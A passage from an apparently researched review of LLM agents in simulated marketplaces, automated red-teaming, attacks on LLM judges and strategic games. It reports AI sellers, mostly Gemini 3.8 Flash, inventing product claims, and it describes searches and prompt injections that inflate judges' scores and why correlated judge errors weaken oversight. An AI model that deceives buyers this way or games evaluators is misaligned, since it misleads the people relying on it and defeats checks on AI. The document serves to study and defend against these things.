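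An LLM judge listed the fields that each description claimed. A second judge from another company agreed with it 97% to 99% of the time on a random sample, so the counts don't seem to depend on the choice of judge.

The table gives averages per description over the last five rounds on Amazon. Where there is a range, it covers the two buyers.

| Descriptions written by | Unsupported claims | Inaccurate claims | Questions answered |
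|---|---|---|---|
| Real vendors (first round) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 87–89% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 91–92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.5–0.7 | 1.1 | 83–93% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6–0.7 | 1.5–1.8 | 89–94% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.6 | 1.2–1.3 | 87–90% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.1–4.9 | 5.1–6.2 | 29–31% |

Tang and colleagues call the growth in claims "toolflation" and found it in all 20 markets, but their definition counts both true and false claims. Under four of the five models, sellers mostly added fields that their own sample output contained, and buyers answered about as many questions as before or slightly more. A description that lists what a tool returns is useful to a buyer. But those sellers also made more inaccurate claims, largely because one sample is weak evidence of what a tool usually does. They also kept the unsupported claims that some vendors had made.

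By contrast, the sellers run by Gemini 3.8 Flash claimed fields that were missing from the samples they had been shown about half the time. They also copied the wording of the most popular tools until the descriptions were nearly the same. Buyers could no longer tell the tools apart and took the first one listed 61% to 79% of the time, compared with the 10% expected if position didn't matter. The share of questions answered fell almost to the 28% expected from random choice on Amazon, and from 74–80% to 40% on Instagram.

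Honest sellers of good tools also lost business, sometimes even when buyers were no worse off. With the vendors' descriptions, buyers chose the best Amazon tool about 63% of the time. With DeepSeek's sellers, its share fell to 21% because buyers moved to other tools that could also answer their questions. With Gemini's sellers, it fell to 11%, and much of its business went to tools that could answer almost nothing.

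#### How the contact database became a product scraper

One of those tools was the database of sellers' contact details. In the Gemini market with Claude Code as the buyer, its seller began with an accurate description and got no customers. By round 4 the seller was describing the database as a tool for looking up products and sellers, and 10 buyers chose it. By round 6 the description closely matched those of the real product tools, and 17 buyers chose it. In round 8 the seller went back to describing it as a contact database, and sales dropped to zero. The seller then resumed the false description and made 53 sales in its best round, although the database could not answer any questions.

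The seller had no memory of earlier rounds, but the sales figures and its rivals' descriptions showed what was working. In the four markets where other models offered the same database to the same buyer, the database ended up with an accurate description and no sales. Claude Opus 5 wrote in capital letters that the database covered sellers, not products.

The one-attempt test of mousepad titles couldn't have produced this kind of adaptation, though its speed here doesn't show how fast real vendors would change. In the Gemini markets, buyers' success took between 2 and 11 rounds to fall clearly below its starting level. Unsupported claims passed the highest level seen under any other model within the first three rewrites, always before or at the same time as the fall in buyers' success. An operator could therefore use these claims as an early warning.

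### Whether competition caused the inflation

Every market always had ten sellers, so the experiment can't show whether more rivals lead to more false claims. False claims did grow over successive rounds of competition, and sellers need rivals to copy from. But a test of competition itself would compare a seller with no rivals to markets of, say, two, ten and fifty sellers.

Tang and colleagues did vary the sellers' instructions in shorter Amazon runs with Claude Code as the buyer. One version added a sentence telling sellers to describe only what their tool returns. Another told them that their revenue depended entirely on being selected. These are the results for rounds 5 to 9:

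| Seller model | Instruction | Unsupported claims | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Original | 3.9 | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Be accurate | 0.8 | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Revenue at stake | 5.4 | 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Original | 0.5 | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Be accurate | 0.6 | 93% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Revenue at stake | 0.5 | 92% |

The request for accuracy made a large difference to Gemini's sellers, and buyers then did better than they had with the real vendors' descriptions. The effect of pressure is less certain because it comes from only one run, and the three runs with the original instruction varied a good deal. The pressure was only a sentence in the prompt, like the loan payment in TruthMarketTwin.

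Economic theory predicts that every seller will inflate its claims, because it can change the description freely, the buyer can't check it, and the seller wants the sale whatever its tool can do. Four of the five models inflated much less than the theory predicts, even though inflated claims could be profitable. A simulation that used only GPT-5.6 Sol would not have revealed the problem at all.

The buyers were easier to fool than many real ones would be. Each question started a new session, so a buyer that had just paid for a useless tool could pick it again straight away, and buyers had no reviews to consult. Tang and colleagues suggest that the store could publish which fields each tool has returned in practice, so that buyers could check sellers' claims.

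### Who thought of the trick

In Magentic Marketplace's manipulation tests, the researchers wrote the fake awards and emergency alerts. The results show which buyers fall for these tactics, but not whether any business would use them. The same limit applies when an LLM writes the text but the researchers choose the tactic. In *SafeGEO* (2026), for example, an LLM writes a product page, but the researchers turn on each tactic separately, such as removing a caveat or adding expert-sounding language.

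Allouah and colleagues let the seller model choose the wording, so it could produce titles they didn't expect. But the prompt asked it to optimise for an AI buyer and explained who the buyer was, so they could expect it to do so. The rule against inventing features also excluded the most obvious way to cheat. Their experiment therefore measures what a seller can gain by asking for better wording within the rules.

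Tang and colleagues gave the sellers a goal but didn't tell them how to reach it. A seller could keep its description, improve it honestly or lie, and the researchers observed which it chose. Only this design can therefore reveal gaming that a market's operator hasn't thought of. For the same reason, the lying is better evidence about the model than the lying in TruthMarketTwin, where the prompt permitted it.

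The sellers had little room for invention because they could change only 300 characters of text. They couldn't, for example, buy reviews or reply faster than a rival. The main measures also cover only the 12 fields. In the final round, DeepSeek's seller described the contact database as the only listing with email addresses and phone numbers. Neither check would count this claim about competitors if it were false. An open-ended simulation can produce unexpected tricks that its measurements don't cover.

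The designs suit different stages of testing. Scripted attacks take little effort to run and give every buyer the same test, so they work well for comparing buyers on known tricks. An operator who wants to know what sellers will come up with has to let them choose what to write. The operator should also try several models as sellers, since the number of unsupported claims differed by a factor of about seven or more between Gemini 3.8 Flash and the others.

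### Listings for AI shoppers in the real world

Real sellers can use the same models as the simulation to write their product descriptions. Their listings may then look much like the simulated ones, as happened with applicants who sent AI-written cover letters unedited. But the forecast would depend on which models sellers use and what they ask the models to do, and there appear to be no public figures on either.

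The broadest evidence that ordinary listings are changing comes from research on a digital marketplace, described in Chicago Booth's *The Quiet Rewrite*. Listings there have shifted "at scale" towards text that influences AI agents, and the effect holds across models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Information useful to human shoppers declined slightly, but the decline was not statistically significant. Chicago Booth suggests that some sellers may be optimising for AI deliberately, while others may be copying successful competitors or using an LLM as a stand-in for human customers. Such copying would resemble what Gemini's sellers did, but a shift in presentation is not evidence of false claims.

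Sellers also have good reasons to use AI when selling to people. Columbia Business School describes seven randomised field experiments on a large shopping platform in 2023 and 2024, one of which involved AI-written product descriptions. The underlying paper, *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), reports that the seven uses of AI raised sales by between zero and 16.3%. A listing that reads as if an LLM wrote it may therefore have been written for people.

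Deliberate manipulation is easier to recognise when it consists of instructions to an AI. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported that 31 companies in 14 industries had tried to bias AI assistants' recommendations by hiding instructions in links, according to *The Injection Paradox* (2026). *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found text aimed at AI readers on thousands of web pages, most of it based on a fairly small number of templates. Both counts show that people do this, but neither measures the share of sellers who do, and the text on the web pages served various purposes besides selling.

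Some of those companies may have made AI models less likely to recommend them. In experiments reported in *The Injection Paradox*, planted text raised a brand's recommendation rate by 23 percentage points with GPT models but lowered it by 18 points with Claude Sonnet and 46 with Claude Opus. Commercial systems have been vulnerable, however. The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) cites a test in which manipulated pages written by researchers raised the recommendation rate of a fictitious camera from 34.0% to 59.4%. Those systems have changed since the test.

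None of this field evidence includes a check of ordinary product claims against the product, and the Gemini sellers did their harm through false claims of that kind. The first round of the Apify markets comes closest, because its descriptions came from real vendors competing for real customers. Those descriptions averaged only 0.5 unsupported claims each on Amazon and none on Instagram. But two of the ten Amazon descriptions promised complete data, or something similar, for tools whose sample output contained fewer than half the fields. Gemini's sellers on Amazon almost stopped making such vague promises and instead named specific fields, many of them falsely.

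Real vendors were still far from severe toolflation in September 2026, when Tang and colleagues ran the markets. Vendors may be more honest than Gemini 3.8 Flash, may fear bad reviews, or may not yet have agents writing their descriptions. The researchers have released the tool names and the code, so anyone could repeat the check on the same 20 listings to see whether the descriptions are drifting toward toolflation.

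## Automated testers compared with human testers

The sellers that Tang and colleagues simulated wanted customers, and their false claims were a by-product. An automated red team looks for weaknesses directly, usually in a loop:

1. Propose a weakness that the system might have.
2. Write a test that would expose it.
3. Run the test.
4. Score the result.
5. Use the score to revise the test or try another weakness.

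Scripted exam answers cover only the middle steps, because people choose which weaknesses to test and nothing changes after the scoring. Facebook's learning bots carried out all five steps but could only choose actions from a list. An LLM can carry out all five in plain language.

Komoravolu and Mrini (2026), in *Agent-Testing Agent*, built an LLM tester of this kind and compared it with ten professional annotators. The two LLM agents it tested, one that plans trips and one that researches and writes Wikipedia-style articles, were not evaluators.

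### How the Agent-Testing Agent works

The Agent-Testing Agent (ATA) first lists the target's likely weaknesses. It reads the target's code for design gaps, such as a missing fallback, interviews the developer one question at a time, and searches the web for papers and bug reports about similar systems. A reasoning model turns these findings into the list, which the developer can correct.

The ATA then tests each weakness three times. For each test, it creates a user with a goal and a manner, such as an impatient traveller who wants something impossible, and plays that user in a conversation with the target. An LLM judge scores the target out of 10.

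The next test is harder if the target did well and easier if it did badly. Difficulty runs from 1 to 10 and starts at 5.5. After a test of difficulty d with score s, the suggested new difficulty is

d + 3 × (2σ((s − 5.5)/2) − 1)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A score of 8 on the first test suggests a difficulty of 7.2 for the second. If the target then scores 4, the second test suggests 6.1. The ATA averages the two suggestions, giving more weight to scores near 5.5, and sets the third test at 6.5. Scores near the middle count for more because a target that sails through a test, or fails it completely, reveals little about where its limit is.

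### What the ATA and the annotators found

Ten annotators each played three invented users with each agent and marked the conversations by the same criteria as the ATA. The human round took ten days, including scheduling, while the ATA finished a run in 20 to 30 minutes. Much of the ten days was probably spent waiting, since the annotators ran only 30 tests per agent. Even so, only the ATA can give a developer results the same afternoon.

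The table shows how many of the ten annotators reported each main problem and how the ATA scored the target on it. Higher scores are better, and a dash means that side didn't raise the problem.

| Problem | Travel: annotators | Travel: ATA score | Wikipedia: annotators | Wikipedia: ATA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing track of context | 7 | 7.2 | 4 | 4.3 |
| Tone | 5 | – | 3 | – |
| Handling constraints | 5 | 6.3 | – | – |
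| Citations | – | – | 8 | 6.0 |
| Structure and formatting | 2 | – | 6 | 7.6 |
| Speed | 1 | 6.9 | 2 | 2.3 |
| Contradictory requests | – | 8.9 | – | 3.5 |
| Unsafe or harmful requests | – | 5.8 | – | 7.4 |

The ATA covered three of the five problems that annotators reported for the travel planner and six of the seven for the Wikipedia writer, counting a few categories left out of the table. It missed tone for both. It also tested nine categories that no annotator had mentioned.

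Komoravolu and Mrini conclude that the ATA finds more diverse and more severe failures than people do, but their scores don't support that very well. Four of the ATA's five extra categories for the travel planner scored above 8, so the planner passed most of these tests. Across both agents, only three of the nine extra categories scored below 6, and the only clearly bad result was the Wikipedia writer's 3.5 for contradictory requests.

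The overlap is also weaker than it looks. Seven annotators complained that the travel planner lost track of context, while the ATA scored it 7.2 on the same issue. Both examined the problem but seem to have disagreed about whether the planner had it.

The ATA and the human annotators also had different tasks. The ATA searched for failures with access to the source code, while the annotators acted as users planning a trip to New York. A fairer comparison would give people the code and ask them to make the agent fail.

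Komoravolu and Mrini also ran a version of the ATA without the code analysis and web search. It scored the same Wikipedia writer 1.7 instead of 6.0 for citations and 8.5 instead of 4.3 for context, so an operator shouldn't rely much on a single score from a tester like this. The cut-down version also reported that the travel planner made up prices and availability, a problem that neither the annotators nor the full ATA had reported.

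### Turning the tester on an evaluator

Most of this design would work for testing an evaluator. The invented user would become a weakly qualified applicant who wants a high score. Reading the code might reveal that a résumé screener counts keywords.

Scoring would change more. An evaluator returns a score or a decision, so the tester can compare the results before and after changing a submission without using a judge. But something still has to check that the change didn't improve the submission. Otherwise the tester will report real improvements as gaming.

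Applicants also lack the tester's access to the code, so they might take months to find a weakness that the tester finds in minutes, or might never find it.

### Whether tests transfer between models

Applicants often don't know which model will judge them, and operators replace models, so it is useful to know whether a weakness in one model is likely to exist in another. Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation*, measured this for difficult questions. These are different from gaming, but a similar loop produces them. An LLM analyzes the questions a target model got wrong, proposes a reason for the errors, and writes new questions to test it. The software keeps the questions that the target fails and groups them into descriptions of its weaknesses.

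Questions written to defeat a strong model, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o, generally defeated weaker ones too. The exception was o1-mini in forecasting. Questions written to defeat it were unusually easy for other models, perhaps because it forecasts poorly despite doing well on other benchmarks.

The choice of tester also mattered. The forecasting test checks for probabilities that contradict one another. For example, a model that gives event A a 50% chance, and event B a 40% chance if A happens, should give the two together a 20% chance. When GPT-4o was the target, questions written by DeepSeek-R1 produced an average inconsistency score of 0.62, compared with 0.33 for those written by Llama 3.1 70B.

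### Automated search against LLM judges

In *Turning Bias into Bugs*, Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026) ran a search against LLM judges that score answers from 1 to 9. The search starts with a good answer and chooses from eight kinds of style change, such as making it longer. Over 25 attempts, an LLM rewrites the answer, the judge scores it, and the search gradually learns which changes raise the score.

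The search succeeded more than 65% of the time, counting any increase in score as a success. It raised scores by an average of 1.3 to 2.0 points, depending on the judge. Static tests, which made one attempt each and mostly used standard prompt injections, raised scores by 0.4 to 1.3 points. The search beat the best static test for every judge, by 0.25 to 0.72 points.

That comparison gives the search 25 attempts and the static tests one. A second experiment, with AI reviewers of research papers, is fairer because every method had repeated attempts. Averaged over five reviewers, choosing the style changes at random achieved about 84% of the search's gain, and repeatedly asking an LLM to polish the paper achieved about 60%. Most of the gain came from repeated attempts and a good list of changes, and the learning added a little more. Some of the gain may also have been luck, since a method that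 keeps its best result benefits when a judge's scores vary, as the students in Taiwan found.

*Review Arcade* (2026) describes a loop that authors could run themselves, in which one LLM reviews a paper, another edits it in response, and the cycle repeats.

Results from other judges are similar but less one-sided. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), adaptive search was the most effective attack on four of five small LLM judges, with a success rate of up to 73.8%. On the fifth, a direct command did about as well as adaptive search, succeeding 60.1% of the time compared with 58.2%.

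Yang and colleagues also tested whether answers tuned to one judge scored better with others, and mostly they did not. Special characters raised scores with Gemini 2.5 Flash but lowered them with o3-mini. But all the judges tended to prefer longer answers, so someone who doesn't know which judge they will face is more likely to gain from padding an answer than from tuning it to one judge. Padding is also much easier to explain to other people.

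### People against software

The largest comparison of human and automated attackers comes from Crucible, a website of security puzzles. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 puzzles about LLMs. Users who automated at least some of their attempts solved 69.5% of the puzzles they tried, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand. On some puzzles that called for creative reasoning, people working by hand were faster when they succeeded.

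People wrote or chose the automation, so the comparison is not strictly between people and software. Those who used automation may also have been more skilled or more determined than those who didn't. The study counted any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated, which makes the comparison less reliable because someone who makes that many attempts is more likely to succeed anyway.

Human testers did better than automated search in a study of protected AI systems. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on a selected set of cases, automated search succeeded 69% of the time and human testers together succeeded every time. The human figure combines the results of testers from a competition with more than 500 participants. Real applicants are also numerous, and only one of them has to find a trick and post it online.

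### What a red team can't say about a population

Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *HEV Generative Sandbox*, offer a useful way to separate the two kinds of test. They simulate people using chatbots and divide the risk of a harmful answer into three factors, which they multiply:

- how often a risky situation comes up
- how likely a user is to act in a way that triggers the problem
- how likely the system is to fail when that happens

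A red team measures only the last factor, and the other two depend on people. In Liu and colleagues' tests, adversarial users produced 4.3 times as much risk as users in the most secure setting. Assuming everyone else resembled that secure group, adversarial users would raise the total risk by about 3% if they made up 1% of users and by 165% if they made up half.

An automated search finds some weaknesses that would never occur to an applicant. In *GradingAttack*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fooled LLM graders by adding text that software had optimised using the grader's internal calculations, which students can't see. Zhang and colleagues found no text of that sort among the hidden résumé instructions they examined. Long before LLM graders, students did discover that they could fool older systems by filling an answer with relevant keywords in no sensible order.

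An automated search can also miss a crude trick. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) describes a test of a commercial judging service run by Alibaba Cloud. An LLM repeatedly rewrote a flawed answer, using the service's scores as feedback, but did not achieve a stable increase. When the researchers combined its rewriting with long passages of irrelevant text, the flawed answer's overall score ranged from about 4 to 8 out of 10. The case involved only one answer, but it shows that a search can keep changing the wording without ever trying extreme length. A student might try that early on, and the trick could spread through the class within days.

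An operator can reduce this risk by starting the search with tricks people already use. Test-preparation forums and past submissions are good places to look for them.

### When the tester shares the evaluator's blind spots

In the ATA, the same agent writes a test and judges the result. Komoravolu and Mrini say that judging a result requires knowing the test's purpose, but they acknowledge that LLMs testing LLMs may favour the failures that LLMs detect. The annotators' complaints about tone are consistent with this concern, but the ATA never tested tone, so that gap was in its planning rather than its judging.

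With an evaluator, the greater danger is misjudging what counts as gaming. Suppose a screener wrongly accepts 100 cover letters because they are fluent, and the tester's judge normally misses 10% of such cases. If the judge's errors are independent of the screener's, it will catch 90 of the 100. If the judge also overrates fluent writing, it might rate 60 of the letters as better applications and catch only 40. The test report would then make the screener look much safer than it is.

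There is good evidence that LLMs make similar mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more alike as models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. The result for developers is a reason to use another company's model as the judge, but in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studied LLMs choosing between pairs of answers, judges from different companies had errors about as closely related as those from the same company. A different type of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLMs with cheaper models designed for making decisions and found that both tended to be wrong in the same places.

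Adding more judges has limited value for the same reason. *Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels* (2026) cites a study by Kohli in which nine LLM judges provided about as much independent information as two. Correlated errors could explain this. By a standard formula for averages, if the errors of every pair of judges have a correlation of ρ, then n judges are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.44, that is about two.

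A preference for AI-written text is an especially awkward flaw in an automated tester, since many applicants now use AI to write. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews highest, but an LLM judge gave them an Elo rating of 310 and gave GPT-5.2's reviews 2,490. On the Elo scale, which is also used in chess, a gap that large means the higher-rated side wins almost every time. A tester that used that judge would probably record an AI rewrite of a weak cover letter as an improvement.

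The safest tests make a change whose value is already known. If the tester adds irrelevant text or a hidden list of skills the applicant lacks, any increase in the score is undeserved, and nobody has to judge whether the application improved. Brown and colleagues' forecasting test doesn't need a judge either, because arithmetic determines whether the probabilities agree. Changes of style are harder to test because a clearer letter may really be better, so the operator needs people to compare a sample of the originals and rewrites without knowing which is which.

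## People and LLMs in the same strategic games

Most of the simulations above had no human group playing under the same rules, so researchers couldn't tell how closely the agents resembled people. Laboratory games make that comparison easy. They have short rules and exact payoffs, and economists have spent decades recording how people play them, so a researcher only has to give an LLM the same instructions.

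### Guessing two-thirds of the average

In the beauty contest, each member of a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the group's average wins. The name comes from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who compared the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers win by choosing the faces that other readers will choose.

Economists describe the possible answers with level-k reasoning, where k is the number of steps a player thinks through:

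- Level 0 players don't consider the others and pick anything, which averages 50.
- Level 1 players expect an average of 50, so they pick two-thirds of that, about 33.
- Level 2 players expect everyone else to pick 33, so they pick 22.
- Level 3 players expect 22 and pick 15.

A level k player picks 50 × (2/3)ᵏ, which approaches 0 as k grows. If everyone picks 0, nobody can gain by changing their own number, so this is the game's Nash equilibrium.

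Most people stop after a step or two of reasoning. In the original 1995 experiment, students' first guesses averaged 36.7. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had five models play the same game and collected 50 answers from each model for each version of the game. The prompt described the opponents and told the model it had the same skills and knowledge as they did.

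| Player | Among undergraduates | Same game, reworded prompt | Among game theory conference audiences |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 36.7 | – | 19.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.2 | 33.5 | 21.6 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 18.7 | 20.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.2 | 17.0 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.9 | 7.5 | 7.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.8 | 6.6 | 0.7 |

With the original prompt, all five models guessed far lower than the students, averaging about 16. Lower guesses were not necessarily better, because the winning number against those students would have been about 24.5. The two GPT models came close to that, but Llama's typical guess would have lost. Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that LLMs tend to expect more sophisticated opponents than people do. A simulated applicant that does this might not try a crude trick because it assumes the employer has already blocked it.

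The description of the opponents also had a large effect on the guesses. GPT-4o guessed 30.4 when its opponents had low scores on a test of whether people check their first intuitions, and 8.6 when they had high scores. People who score higher on that test do guess lower, so the model moved in the right direction. Less reassuringly, replacing a few words in the prompt with synonyms moved GPT-4o mini's guess by 11 points, almost to the human average, and halved Gemini's.

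A model chosen because it matches people in one group may not match them in another. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters averaged 34.1 among undergraduates, very close to the human average. Among conference audiences, it averaged 33.1, while people averaged 19.0.

The models also played poorly in the two-player version, where the lower number always wins. If one player picks 20 and the other 50, the average is 35 and the target is 23.3, which is closer to 20. Picking 0 can therefore never lose, but the models averaged between 19 and 26 against a first-year student. People play this version poorly too, as only about 10% of students in the original experiment chose 0.

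Some evidence suggests the opposite. *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* reports that its LLM agents reasoned at levels 0 to 1, lower than people usually do, although their guesses moved towards the equilibrium over repeated rounds, as people's do.

People's behaviour can also depend on who they are playing against. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), more people chose zero against LLMs than against other people, because they expected LLMs to reason further. Applicants may likewise behave differently if they know an AI will read their applications, so data on how people approach a human recruiter could be the wrong benchmark for how they approach an AI one.

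### A game with no famous solution

The beauty contest appears in many textbooks, so a model may reproduce the analysis instead of working it out. *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a less familiar test of the same skill, the 11–20 money request game. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20 shekels.

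The obvious request is 20, which is level 0. Someone who expects the other player to ask for 20 should ask for 19 and collect 39, which is level 1. Someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. People typically ask for 17, or level 3.

Gao and colleagues ran the game 1,000 times with each of eight models in early 2024. The more advanced ones, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, mostly asked for 19 or 20 shekels, so they used about two fewer steps of reasoning than people. Some misread the rules as giving the bonus to the player who asked for one shekel more.

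The researchers then asked the models to recite the instructions for both games. The models did so correctly 75% to 100% of the time for the beauty contest and almost never for the 11–20 game. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that memory accounts for some of their apparent sophistication in the beauty contest.

Those models are old, and current ones would probably reason further. But a company's new résumé screener is more like the 11–20 game than the beauty contest, because nobody has published a solution to it, so how a model plays a famous game is weak evidence of how it would approach the screener.

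### Models that cooperate too much or too little

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) collects comparisons of LLMs and people from 15 studies. In most of them, the LLMs were fairer than people, more cooperative or closer to the equilibrium. Exceptions include games in which two players have to coordinate, where LLMs did worse. The collection is useful for judging the general direction of the differences but not their size, because Teo took many entries from abstracts and often found no figure to extract.

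In a prisoner's dilemma, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people. In this game, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In a typical version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting therefore earns more whatever the other player does, but two defectors do worse than two cooperators.

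Affonso (2026) tested 25 models in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* and found that cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Modellers therefore can't assume that LLMs are always too cooperative and adjust for it.

Those rates are only roughly comparable with the human 37%, because the human figure comes from single-round games and the models usually played ten rounds. The strongest models also played only against fixed programs, with one run per pairing, while the cheaper ones played one another as well. But this difference in opponents can't explain the gap between the most and least cooperative models. When the other player had just cooperated, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 2%.

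A new release can behave very differently from earlier models in the same family. Cooperation fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o mini to 6.3% with GPT-5 mini, but rose from 8.3% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% with Gemini 3 Flash. Upgrading the model behind a simulated population could therefore sharply raise or lower cooperation even if the evaluator and the people it judges stayed the same.

The last round is revealing because nobody can punish a player who defects in it. People's cooperation declines gradually, to about 10% to 20% in the last round. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of last rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round, but never in the tenth and last. This matters when simulating sellers who are about to leave a marketplace. The GPT-4o sellers in TruthMarketTwin knew when the market would close and showed no clear surge in false sales, but sellers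 run by Gemini 3 Pro might have produced one.

### Contributions that fall among people and rise among models

An operator also needs to know how behaviour changes between the first round and the last. Teo tested this in a second paper, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a working draft that covers only Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models. Teo used 360 set-ups, which combined six model sizes, five temperatures (settings that control how random a model's output is), two levels of numerical compression, two types of training and three wordings of the task.

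The main test was a public goods game with groups of four. In each of ten rounds, every player gets 20 tokens and decides how many to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to all four players. A player who contributes c therefore earns

20 − c + 0.4 × (total contributions of all four players).

A player who contributes a token loses 0.6 overall, but the other three gain 1.2 between them. If everyone contributes everything, each player earns 32, and if nobody contributes, each keeps 20.

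Among 96 people in St. Gallen, Switzerland, contributions fell by an average of 0.91 tokens a round. The LLMs' contributions rose slightly on average at every model size, by between 0.13 and 0.24 tokens a round. A few set-ups produced a decline, of at most 0.63 tokens a round, and all of them used the same small model with a competitive wording.

Economists often attribute the human decline to the many people who contribute roughly what they expect from others, get less than they expected, and cut back. Teo asked the largest Qwen model what it would contribute if the others gave a certain amount. It added 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each extra token from the others, compared with 0.5 to 0.7 for people. Teo concludes that the model reacts to others' contributions much as people do but doesn't revise its play as the game goes on.

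That may be right, but matching the human reaction wouldn't guarantee a decline. Suppose players always give 4 tokens, plus 0.6 for each token the others gave on average. A group that starts at 10 stays at 10. Without the fixed 4 tokens, contributions fall from 10 to 6 to 3.6. Players react equally strongly to others in both cases, but in the first they still give 4 tokens when others give nothing.

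#### Penalties that backfire

In another version, players could pay to punish one another after each round. This raises contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens among people, but lowered them by between 0.25 and 2.3 among the models. At three of the six sizes, the players who had contributed most tended to receive the most punishment.

An operator who tested a deterrent on these agents would have concluded that penalties make behaviour worse, even though the evidence from people shows that they improve it a great deal.

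#### The last round again

Teo also told the models when they had reached the final round. The largest model still contributed its usual amount at four of the five temperatures, whereas Affonso found that newer Gemini models always defect at the end. Teo suggests that the models in Affonso's study could work backwards from the end because they were larger.

Model size can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in most last rounds. The prompts may also have contributed, since Teo's prompts called for only a number, which gave the models little room to work through the remaining rounds.

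### The right spread from the wrong mix

Raising the temperature may not give a simulated population the variety of a real one. In Teo's public goods game, it spread out the first contributions, but around a single typical value. In the beauty contest, human guesses form several clusters because people reason to different depths, while each Qwen model's guesses fell at one or two values. The largest model guessed 44.44, two-thirds of two-thirds of 100, nearly every time at every temperature.

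None of the 360 set-ups reproduced the distribution of human contributions in the public goods game. Teo measured the largest gap between the share of people and the share of agents who contributed up to a given amount. That gap averaged between 40 and 52 percentage points over the rounds at every model size. Pooling agents with different settings brought the spread of contributions closer to the human one, which suggests a modeller should vary the agents instead of the randomness.

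The mix of applicants matters even when the totals agree. In one invented population, 30% of applicants pad every résumé they send and 70% never do. In another, every applicant has a 30% chance of padding each résumé. A survey of one hiring round would find 30% padding in both. After ten applications each, 30% of the first population have padded at least once, compared with 97% of the second.

The two populations also respond differently to enforcement. If the employer catches and bans everyone who pads, padding stops after one round in the first population. In the second, 30% of the remaining applicants pad in the next round, and the employer keeps banning people who would usually have sent an honest résumé. A simulation that varied its applicants only by raising the temperature would be closer to the second population, even if real applicants resembled the first.

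### Learning to beat a predictable opponent

The known solution to rock-paper-scissors is to play at random. But when the opponent follows a pattern, a player can do much better by finding it. Learning to game an evaluator that applies the same rule every time is similar. In both cases, the player makes a move, sees the result and tries to work out what produced it.

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared people and LLMs at this task. The human data came from an earlier experiment in which 411 people played against 15 bots in games of 300 rounds. A win scored 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 and the open model GPT OSS 120B then played under similar conditions. Each model played 20 games against every bot, making 90,000 choices.

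Seven of the bots follow a fixed rule 90% of the time. The simplest one cycles through rock, paper and scissors in that order. After rock, it will probably play paper, so the right reply is scissors. The other eight bots look for patterns in the player's own moves and play whatever beats the move they predict. They are more like an evaluator that its operator keeps retraining.

#### Who beat which bots

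Someone who plays at random wins a third of the rounds. Compared with that, the results were as follows.

| Bots | How they choose | People | Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | From their own last move or the player's | Well above chance | Well above chance |
| 5–6 | From the result of the last round | Near chance | Above chance |
| 7 | From the last result and their own last change of move | Near chance | Near chance |
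| Hardest two of 8–15 | By predicting the player's next move | Below chance | Slightly above chance |

Overall, the two Gemini models and GPT-5.1 won more often than people, largely because they approached the best possible win rate against the fixed bots sooner. Wang and colleagues report that people eventually reached a similar rate. That presumably applies to the simpler bots, since people stayed near chance overall against bots 5 and 6.

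GPT OSS 120B's win rate instead fell as the game went on, perhaps because the model couldn't make use of a long history. Gaming would spread faster in a simulation filled with GPT-5.1 agents than it does among people, but it might fade in one filled with GPT OSS 120B agents.

Adaptive bots were harder for both people and LLMs to beat. Against the hardest two, even the strong models did little more than avoid being predictable. So an evaluator that keeps learning may be much harder to exploit than a fixed one, at least in a game where the evaluator has a good reply to every move. But a screener that has to reward real skills has less freedom to change its rule.

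#### What the fitted programs show

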